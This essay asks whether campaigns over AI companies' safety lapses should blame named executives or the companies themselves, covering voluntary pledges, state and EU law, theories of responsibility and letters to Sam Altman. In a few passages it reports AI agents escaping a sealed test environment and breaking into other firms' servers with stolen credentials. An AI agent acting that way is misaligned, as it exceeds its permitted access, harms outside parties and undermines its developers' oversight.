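# Naming executives or companies in public campaigns over AI safety lapses

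## AI safety promises and the people who answer for them

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2023 they have made public promises about keeping those systems safe. Former employees, campaign groups, reporters and public officials watch whether the companies keep their word. A safety lapse is a company's failure to do what it promised, or what its critics say it owed the public, to keep its AI systems safe. Critics who believe they have found a lapse can blame the company or a named leader, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI. The choice matters because breaking many of these promises carries no legal penalty, so enforcement depends largely on public criticism.

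### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a system acquires in training and its most essential part, and make it easier for outsiders to report security holes. They would develop watermarks or similar marks to show users when a machine had made a picture or a recording, and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. In two looser pledges, they agreed to research harms to society such as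 bias, and to work on AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023. Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen signatories.

The companies' voluntary pledges to the White House did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much of the wording too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise. The July version also covered only models more powerful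 overall than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and the other systems people were using. Nobody set up monitoring or penalties. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on what they had made public, and the average score was 53 percent.

A second set of promises came out of an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and others that had joined by February 2025. These promises were more exact than the first set, and each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

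A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding if they prove dangerous. These rules are built around risk thresholds. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon poses an intolerable risk unless strong protections surround it. The company then tests new models for that ability, and if one comes close to the threshold, the framework specifies which protections must be in place before work or release goes ahead. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection would bring its risk below the threshold. They also agreed to assign roles and responsibilities for this work inside the company, but did not commit to telling the public who holds them. They can change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes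 publicly.

Developers usually publish the test results in a system card or model card, which describes how they tested a model and what they found. The framework sets out what the company will do in general, and the card is the main public evidence of whether it did so for a particular model.

### How companies fall short

The easiest lapse to see is a late or missing report. If a company releases a model and publishes the report weeks later, or never, anyone can confirm it by checking the dates. Companies can also delay or withhold the access they promised to testers. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul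 Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

A weakened pledge is harder to judge. The company may have moved a threshold in its framework or turned a firm commitment into an intention. The Seoul text allows revision with reasons, so a weaker rule is not by itself a broken promise. Critics have to argue that the company gave bad reasons or none, or that the public was relying on the old version.

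Some lapses stay hidden because the people who know about them cannot talk. A departing employee who signs a non-disparagement agreement promises not to criticize the company. If the employee would lose money by speaking, and the contract also forbids mentioning the contract itself, outsiders may not learn for years that the public account is incomplete.

The last kind is a failed safeguard. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from the sealed environment where the company was testing it and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI announced the incident itself. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI's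 safety promises deceptive and the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes in its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, answered that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

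Pusateri's reply shows why critics and companies so often argue about different questions when they discuss lapses. A missing card is a fact about one company on one date, but when a safeguard fails, the two sides may agree on every event and still dispute whether the company was careless or whether nobody yet knows how to prevent such failures.

### Reputation and the law

A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces consequences only if other people impose them. Customers may leave, researchers may take jobs elsewhere, and legislators may decide that the industry needs rules. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its reputation on the claim that safety comes before winning the race, which gives it more at stake than most companies. At its stock market debut in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,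 pledged to take as long as necessary over each system and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

A company's concern for its reputation with investors can discourage it from keeping safety promises. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing. A company can therefore improve its reputation with a promise it has not acted on, until somebody checks.

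Since 2025 lawmakers have made part of this a legal duty. California came first with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The law puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. They must tell a state office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

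The California law covers some of the lapses above better than others. A missing report is now a violation, but a company may still weaken a pledge if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. No contract may stop employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks from taking their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not extend this protection to disclosures to reporters or campaign groups. For failed safeguards, the law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside the definition.

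New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are almost word for word the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the unit on 17 November. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

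California and New York both exempt the incident reports from public records law. Officials will read them, but campaigners will see only anonymous yearly summaries, so a public campaign still depends on what companies choose to disclose, what employees reveal and what reporters find.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on penalties. Providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks. The Commission can demand information or access to a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and require it to withdraw a model from the market. However, it calls technical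 talks with the companies its "first tool of choice". Most of the large developers signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply. Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed any of it when the new powers took effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

The lawyer Andreas Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies' AI agents hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents. As of early December 2026, the duties exist on both sides of the Atlantic,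 but enforcement has barely begun.

### Who runs the companies

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, a part of Google, under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Elon Musk founded and runs xAI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which has an AI business alongside Facebook and Instagram.

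Someone other than the chief executive may approve a model's release, and companies publish only part of the procedure. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board could reverse it. Under Anthropic's policy of the same year, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision together. Google DeepMind's framework left the decision to internal governance bodies, which makes it much harder for an outsider to link a particular release to a particular person.

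Boards add another layer of accountability. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. NPR reported that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust.

The new laws do little to settle who is personally accountable. California penalizes developers, but not their executives, for breaking the publication and reporting rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for safety complaints. At least once a quarter, they must share the complaints and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a complaint accuses, which will make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about reported problems.

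### Who the critics are

Former staff have the best information and often the most to lose. Several who left OpenAI in 2024 publicly raised concerns about its safety work.

The Midas Project is a small nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and publicizes changes to them. The Tech Oversight Project, an American advocacy group, campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies. In 2025 the two groups published The OpenAI Files, a collection of documents and testimony about how Altman and others have run the company. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes street protests. Its members want governments to halt the training of more powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe.

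The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, and critics have since been able to quote it back to them. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit, organized the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause for six months. It also follows the law closely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which it publishes, covered the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

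Reporters expose many lapses, and the groups above rely heavily on their work. Legislators and attorneys general, unlike campaigners, can compel an answer. Musk also belongs on the list, but his place is awkward because he co-founded OpenAI, later sued it and runs a competitor that has drawn safety complaints of its own.

These critics all have to decide whether to accuse the company or its leaders. The company signs the commitments and pays the fines, but at some companies the published rules give one or two people the final decision on a release, and the same people make the promises in public. It seems plausible that they would respond to blame that a company can ignore. The test is whether blaming a named leader has changed what an AI company did about safety when criticism of the company had not.

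## What it means to name an executive

Criticism is executive-directed if it holds a named leader responsible for a lapse, and company-directed if it holds the company responsible and singles out no leader. A critic can name a chief executive in a letter without blaming that person for anything, so readers have to check what the critic claims about the person to tell which kind it is.

### Five ways to name a leader

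In the weakest form of naming, the critic addresses a letter or petition to an executive but makes no claim about what the executive did. A text that names an executive only in this way still counts as directed at the company.

A decision claim ties the leader to a specific act or omission, such as approving a release before the testers had finished. It is easier to check than most claims, because either the leader approved the release or somebody else did. A critic of Altman can start from OpenAI's published rules on who approves a release, while a critic of Hassabis would probably need a leak or a witness.

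A critic who makes a character claim argues that the leader is dishonest or reckless, and so unfit to run a company that builds dangerous technology. The evidence is usually a series of episodes, some of which may have nothing to do with safety. The critic has to show that the episodes form a pattern and that the pattern affects how the company handles risk.

An office claim holds a leader answerable because of their position, regardless of what they knew. MeriTalk reported that in August 2026, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei after security incidents involving their companies' models. Such a request makes sense even if neither man knew about the incidents beforehand.

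Finally, a plaintiff can make the leader a defendant, as Musk did when he sued Altman along with OpenAI in 2024. A court can then order the leader to pay or to do something. The complaint usually also contains decision or character claims, but it fails unless the leader personally owed someone a legal duty.

Phrases such as "OpenAI's leadership" are harder to classify. The critic is blaming people, but each of them can assume the critic means somebody else. Because the phrase doesn't single out any leader, using it counts as criticizing the company.

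### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a company releases a model without the safety report it promised. Its chief executive is causally responsible if something he did or failed to do helped cause the release. He is morally responsible only if he also had a real choice and either knew what was happening or was at fault for not knowing. He has role responsibility because his job requires him to answer for the release and put things right, even if a subordinate arranged it. He is legally responsible only if a law or contract attaches a consequence to him personally.

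A person often has some of these four kinds of responsibility but not others. An engineer who uploaded the model on instructions helped cause the release but may deserve no blame for it. The chief executive may have been on vacation and still have to explain the release to a legislature. If he ordered it knowing that it broke California's publication rules, he would be morally responsible, but the company would pay the fine under that law.

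| Form of naming | Responsibility the critic asserts | What would rebut the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Address | None | There is nothing to rebut |
| Decision claim | Causal, and moral if the leader knew the risk and had a choice | Somebody else decided, or the leader had a good excuse |
| Character claim | Moral, across many acts | The episodes are false, or they are unusual for the leader |
| Office claim | Role | The matter lay outside the leader's authority |
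| Lawsuit | Legal | The duty in question does not bind individuals |

Critics get into trouble when they claim a kind of responsibility they haven't proved. Because Altman runs OpenAI, they can hold him responsible, as its head, for any lapse there. But his position is no evidence that he knew about the lapse, let alone lied about it.

### The problem of many hands

Decision claims are hard to prove in any large organization. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's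 conduct contributed to the result and whether the official acted knowingly and freely. Officials have excuses for each test, such as "my advice made no difference" or "nobody told me", and Thompson's method is to work out when such an excuse holds.

Many people take part in releasing an AI model. Researchers train it, a product team sets the date, testers work in whatever time is left, a safety group gives advice, an executive approves the release, and a board can object. If the testing proves inadequate, each of them can truthfully point to someone else's part in it.

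Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, returned to the problem and included a corporate disaster, the 2010 explosion of BP's oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. He advises describing the failure narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the spill's environmental harm, but investigators may well find out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. For the same reason, a critic can more easily prove that a chief executive cut testing from a month to a week than that he endangered humanity.

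Thompson accepts that organizations can bear responsibility and would not rule out fining them. But he objects to holding only the organization responsible, because then everyone in it is equally to blame or nobody is. He adds that individuals will suffer many of the consequences anyway and will have to carry out the reforms. His example is the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commissioners wrote sentences such as "information was not shared", and Thompson points out that anyone who wanted to redesign the offices at fault could not tell from such sentences which ones they were.

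Blaming the person at the top also has drawbacks. Thompson notes that when a leader "takes responsibility" as a public ritual, the leader typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops. An office claim can therefore let a company off lightly if critics accept an apology and stop there. Thompson would rather assign named people in advance to oversee the organization's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame after the next failure. The Seoul commitments only partly do this, because the companies can keep the names to themselves.

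### Whether a company can deserve blame

The philosophers Peter French and Philip Pettit have argued that companies can be blameworthy in their own right. If companies cannot do wrong, then "OpenAI broke its promise" is only shorthand, and a careful critic should identify the people who broke it.

French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of a chart of who holds which position and a statement of the company's basic policies, and that when an employee's act carries out those policies and follows the procedural rules, the company itself has acted intentionally. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, objects that anyone can draw a chart. He imagines drawing one for an organization made up of himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The chart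 does not make Johnson a party to the graffiti. Something has to connect the people to the structure before their acts can count as the acts of one body, and Strudler finds no account of that connection in French.

Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must face significant choices, be able to recognize the relative value of the options, and be able to choose in light of those values. Pettit argues that organized groups such as businesses routinely meet all three. He adds that blaming the company is not redundant when some of its members are also to blame, because the members may have excuses that the company lacks.

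Pettit's argument rests partly on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a model, and the company's rules call for release if the tests were thorough and the protections work, and forbid it otherwise.

| | Were the tests thorough? | Do the protections work? | Should the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
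| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the two questions separately, both pass, so under the rules the company releases the model. Yet two of the three managers, B and C, can sincerely say that they would have held it back. The company has no such excuse, because its own procedure produced the decision. Pettit concludes that a group can hold views and purposes that nobody could work out from its members' individual views and purposes.

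Strudler grants that such group agents may exist and asks who belongs to them. In Pettit's account, ordinary employees belong because they have committed themselves to stand behind what the company's spokespersons say. Strudler tests this on Volkswagen, where managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with devices that hid their true emissions during official tests. The people who installed windshields or served lunch had agreed to do those jobs for pay. Nobody consulted them about the scheme, and they had made no commitment that could make it theirs. Strudler concludes that a group of managers and the engineers they enlisted committed the fraud, not Volkswagen as a whole.

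Even if Strudler is right, his argument does not single out the chief executive. It applies to the managers who planned the act and anyone who knowingly helped them, who may be a dozen people the public has never heard of. Strudler also has in mind very large, publicly traded corporations like Volkswagen, where most workers have no say in significant decisions. His argument is weaker for companies where much of the staff joined to pursue a stated mission and argues openly about whether the company is keeping to it.

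Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that Thompson and Pettit both give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. They trace the supposed shortfalls in personal responsibility mainly to the method of analysis. If they are right, a critic who cannot find a responsible person should look harder before blaming the company instead. But critics can sensibly criticize a company without resolving this dispute. The company made the promise and has the money and staff to keep it, which is reason enough to demand that it do so.

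### The wording of three texts

On 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Altman about whistleblowers, safety reviews and his private investments. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2024) mixes most of the forms of naming. They address Altman throughout, but for long stretches they blame OpenAI or "OpenAI's leadership". One complaint is that GPT-4 went into a test version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. They also repeat a claim about Altman's character, that he had not been "consistently candid", but only as the judgment of the directors who dismissed him in 2023.

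Most of the letter is company-directed, but the passage on Altman's investments is executive-directed. Warren and Trahan write that he controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit and that his stake rose by $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content. He had also put more than $1 million into RainAI, a chip startup, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. They tell him that being on both sides of such deals "may strengthen your incentive to release products as quickly as possible" and undermine "your responsibility as CEO". The last phrase is an explicit office claim. They do not make a decision claim, because they write "may" and do not say that Altman rushed any particular product for his own gain.

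They asked for answers to five groups of questions by 22 August:

- how many reports had come in through OpenAI's anonymous hotline, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it
- copies of every employee handbook since January 2022, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would govern if the two conflicted
- copies of the messages in which OpenAI told staff that it had dropped its non-disparagement terms
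- an account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto
- the company's conflicts policy, any investigations of Altman's conflicts by its audit committee, and whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or stay out of decisions

The flowchart would have eased the problem of many hands at OpenAI, because outsiders could have used it to identify who had allowed a release. No reply to Warren and Trahan from Altman or OpenAI appears to be public. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reported that the company had answered five other senators on 31 July and that Altman had posted about its exit agreements on 1 August, but both statements came before Warren and Trahan wrote. Congress was still concerned with Altman's outside interests in May 2026,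 when the House Oversight Committee (2026) told him that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest where nonprofits invest in startups and other businesses.

Secondhand accounts of the Warren and Trahan letter could give readers quite different ideas of its target. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) put Altman in the headline. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024), a law firm's summary of the same letter, mentions only "the CEO of a tech company" and names neither Altman nor OpenAI. Anyone who classifies campaigns by their headlines will therefore get some of them wrong.

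In one sentence of The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), executive director Sacha Haworth accuses Altman of self-dealing and of declining to spend money on making products safe, and alleges that he "repeatedly lied to board members". The sentence is executive-directed because all three accusations are against Altman himself. The word "repeatedly" turns the alleged lies into a character claim. The allegation about product safety is a vague decision claim. Haworth gives no date or sum, so a reader cannot check it and Altman would find it hard to disprove.

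In her next sentence, which begins with "They're", she returns to blaming the company. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, also quoted in the release, criticizes OpenAI's restructuring and does not mention Altman. The summary of findings lists broken safety commitments and threats to employees' equity without identifying the people responsible. The two groups accuse a person in the release's most quotable line, but all the remedies they propose are changes to the company. They ask OpenAI to keep its profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

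*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which a coalition of academics, technologists and campaigners signed around the time of Anthropic's public offering in 2026, is directed only at the company. Its signatories attribute every act they condemn to "Anthropic" or "the company", and they don't mention Amodei, his co-founders or even "leadership". They still use harsh language, accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and of a "reckless attempt to amass power". With words like "quietly" and "reckless", they impute a state of mind to the company, as they would if they were criticizing a person's character. A reader who agrees with Pettit can take these words literally, but one who agrees with Strudler has to read them as accusations against unnamed managers.

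### Two hard cases

Some letters address a chief executive but criticize only the company. Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent one to Altman on 22 July 2024, and the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published it. They asked him twelve questions, all about OpenAI, including whether it would honor its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release.

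In the Schatz letter, the senators often write "you", and replacing the word with "OpenAI" shows whether they mean the company or the executive. Their reference to the commitments "that you and other leading AI companies made" with the White House keeps its meaning after the change. The same change would make Warren and Trahan's statement that "you control 7.6% of Reddit" false. By this test, the Schatz letter names the executive only as its addressee and is directed at the company. OpenAI handled it as company business, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed the reply.

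The substitution does not always give a clear answer. In a letter of 10 August 2026, Greg Casar of Texas and other House members reminded Altman that "you" said in a podcast interview that "you" had paused training (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Only a person can give an interview, but the company paused the training. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained of "your unwillingness to provide Members of Congress with the information" they had requested, which could describe Altman's attitude or the company's conduct. When the wording fits both, the fairer reading is the one that does not accuse a named person.

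The other hard case is a lapse that the leader did not know about but should have. Casar and his colleagues wrote about the Hugging Face break-in, which they said "your company failed to detect for several days". Here they blame the company and do not claim that Altman knew of the break-in while it was happening. A critic could go further and make an office claim at once, because a chief executive has to answer for what the company fails to notice. Moral blame would depend on whether he had a good excuse for not knowing.

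Thompson sets a demanding standard for that excuse. Some kinds of fault are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions, so a critic does not have to show that an executive should have foreseen the particular thing a subordinate did. Casar and his colleagues asked two questions relevant to this standard: whether anyone had warned the company of such an incident, and what rules determine when one must be reported to its leadership. If OpenAI had a sound rule and somebody ignored it, Altman's ignorance would be a fairly good excuse. If there was no rule, the critic could make a decision claim about that omission, provided the danger was plain enough beforehand that a competent chief executive would have made one.

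Addressing a letter to an executive can make it harder for them to claim ignorance later. The five senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 did not blame him for anything, but they asked how employees could raise safety concerns and what happened to those concerns afterwards. If OpenAI later ignored a warning from its staff, he could hardly say that nobody had raised the problem with him.

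## Why a named person might act when a company does not

A critic who names an executive usually wants more than a fair allocation of blame. The critic hopes that the executive will do something the company has so far refused to do. That hope depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. An identifiable leader can reverse the lapse.
2. Being named costs that leader something that criticism of the company does not.
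3. The cost outweighs what the leader gains by carrying on.
4. The change lasts once public attention fades.

### The power to reverse a lapse

A missing document is the easiest lapse for one person to fix. If OpenAI released a model without a system card, Altman could order his staff to publish one, which might take only a few days if the testers had finished their work. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), he or his designee still has the final say on releases.

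Other people can now overrule Altman. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. A critic who wants to stop a release therefore has at least two people to address, Altman and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Few members of the public would recognize Kolter's name, and a campaign aimed only at Altman puts no pressure on Kolter.

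The right person to name is harder to find at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus for its stock market listing does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. At Google DeepMind, internal bodies decide on releases, so a critic who names Hassabis may be naming someone who argued for the safer course and was overruled.

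The main objection to this premise is that a leader cannot reverse some lapses. Nobody could undo the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agent. Altman could order stronger barriers around the next test, but he could not guarantee that they would hold if OpenAI's spokesperson was right that every major lab has the same problem. The premise works best for lapses that somebody can end by making a decision, such as publishing a report or releasing former employees from a contract, and works badly for those that require a technical discovery.

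### What the experiments found about blame

A company cannot feel shame. Amy Sepinwall, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, argued similarly in *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014) that corporations are incapable of emotion and cannot appreciate what it feels like to be wronged. If so, public anger can shame a company only through the people in it, and some of that anger can fall on people who had no part in the wrong. After BP's oil spill in 2010, some of the public's anger fell on BP-branded gas stations. BP had sold the stations years before, so their independent owners suffered for it.

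Psychologists have studied whether people punish a wrongdoer more harshly when they know who it is. The best-known experiment is in *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005). Participants played a game in which each could keep money or share it with a group, to everyone's benefit. Those who shared could then spend some of their own money to punish players who hadn't. The selfish player was identified to only some of the contributors, and the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the player. Contributors punished identified players more and reported more anger at them, and the difference in anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment.

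Later studies have often contradicted this result, which seems to favor naming executives. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Theresa Blanke and Mathias Twardawski's plan for an experiment, reviews these studies. In 2009 Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more harshly but found that people punished them more mildly. In two experiments reported in *Law and Identifiability* (2017), Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut found that people were more lenient toward an offender they could identify when the offense was minor, such as littering or breach of contract. In 2019 Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir tested accusations of sexual harassment in three experiments with almost 4,000 participants. People who knew an alleged offender's first name judged him more favorably and were less willing to support disciplinary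 action or criminal charges.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the punisher's relation to the offense explains the disagreement. In the 2005 game the punishers had lost money themselves, while in most of the studies that found leniency they were bystanders. Tehila Kogut's 2011 work fits this explanation fairly well. Her participants wanted to punish an identified offender more severely when she asked them to take the victim's side, and less severely when she asked them to take the offender's. In a second study she assigned no side, and people were again more lenient toward an identified offender.

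Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. Blanke and Twardawski planned to have participants read about a pickpocketing as the victim or as an onlooker, with the thief identified or anonymous. A scientific review platform accepted the plan in September 2024, before the researchers had collected any data (Conry-Murray, 2024, *Punishing Offenders*). No results appear to be public.

Another reason for caution about the 2005 punishment result is that the theory behind it has lost much of its support, though the result could still be sound. Small and Loewenstein explained the result by proposing that people feel any emotion more strongly toward an identified target. Their theory also predicts that people will give more to an identified victim than to an anonymous one, which psychologists believed for decades. But in a 2024 reanalysis, Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that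 the average effect on giving is absent, and several attempts to replicate the effect have failed.

Most people are bystanders to an AI company's safety lapses. A late system card, for example, has no obvious victim. But former employees who stood to lose their shares for speaking out are victims, and so are the owners of a server that an AI agent broke into. If Blanke and Twardawski are right, naming the chief executive would make these victims angrier and the rest of the public a little more forgiving. That would be bad for a campaign that needs many supporters, but it could suit one that mainly hopes to influence the company's own staff.

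All of these studies compared a known person with an unknown one, whereas a critic of OpenAI has to choose between a person and a company. *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) tested something closer to that choice. In four experiments, participants saw companies as able to have intentions but unable to feel pain. As a result, companies aroused anger when they did wrong but no sympathy when they were victims. People also had less sympathy for an organization than for its chief executive.

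Critics can make the public angry at a company without naming a person, and naming its leader introduces someone the public can feel sorry for. The sympathy finding concerned victims, not wrongdoers, so it doesn't show that people pity executives who deserve blame. But an executive under heavy attack can start to look like a victim, especially if the attack turns out to be unfair.

In a smaller study with a similar result, Mark Plitt of Baylor College of Medicine and colleagues gave some of their 40 subjects short accounts of good, neutral and bad acts by people or corporations. A corporation's bad acts drew somewhat more negative emotion than the same acts by a person, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015). With so few subjects, this is only weak evidence against the idea that a human target makes people angrier.

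The better argument for the premise is that blame aimed at a company is shared among many people. Even if naming a person does not make the public angrier, the same amount of anger may hurt that person much more than it hurts any one of the thousands who work for a company. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they measured how victims and onlookers reacted, not whether the wrongdoers later behaved better. Field studies of public shaming are more useful on that point.

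### Who can remove a leader

The most serious personal consequence a campaign could have for an executive is the loss of their job. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

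An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when critics blame a leader for a safety lapse. It is more useful as evidence about how credible the threat of dismissal is. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman and more information than any outside critic, but they could not make their decision last a week. Later directors would remember that some of those who dismissed him lost their own seats.

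The episode also showed that Altman's support came from the employees and investors who brought him back. They could presumably weaken him by withdrawing that support, so a campaign that persuaded OpenAI's researchers might worry him more than one that persuaded its directors. The episode hurt his reputation too. Warren and Trahan repeated the board's phrase about his candor nine months later, and critics were still attacking his honesty in 2026.

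OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, partly to address this concern. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

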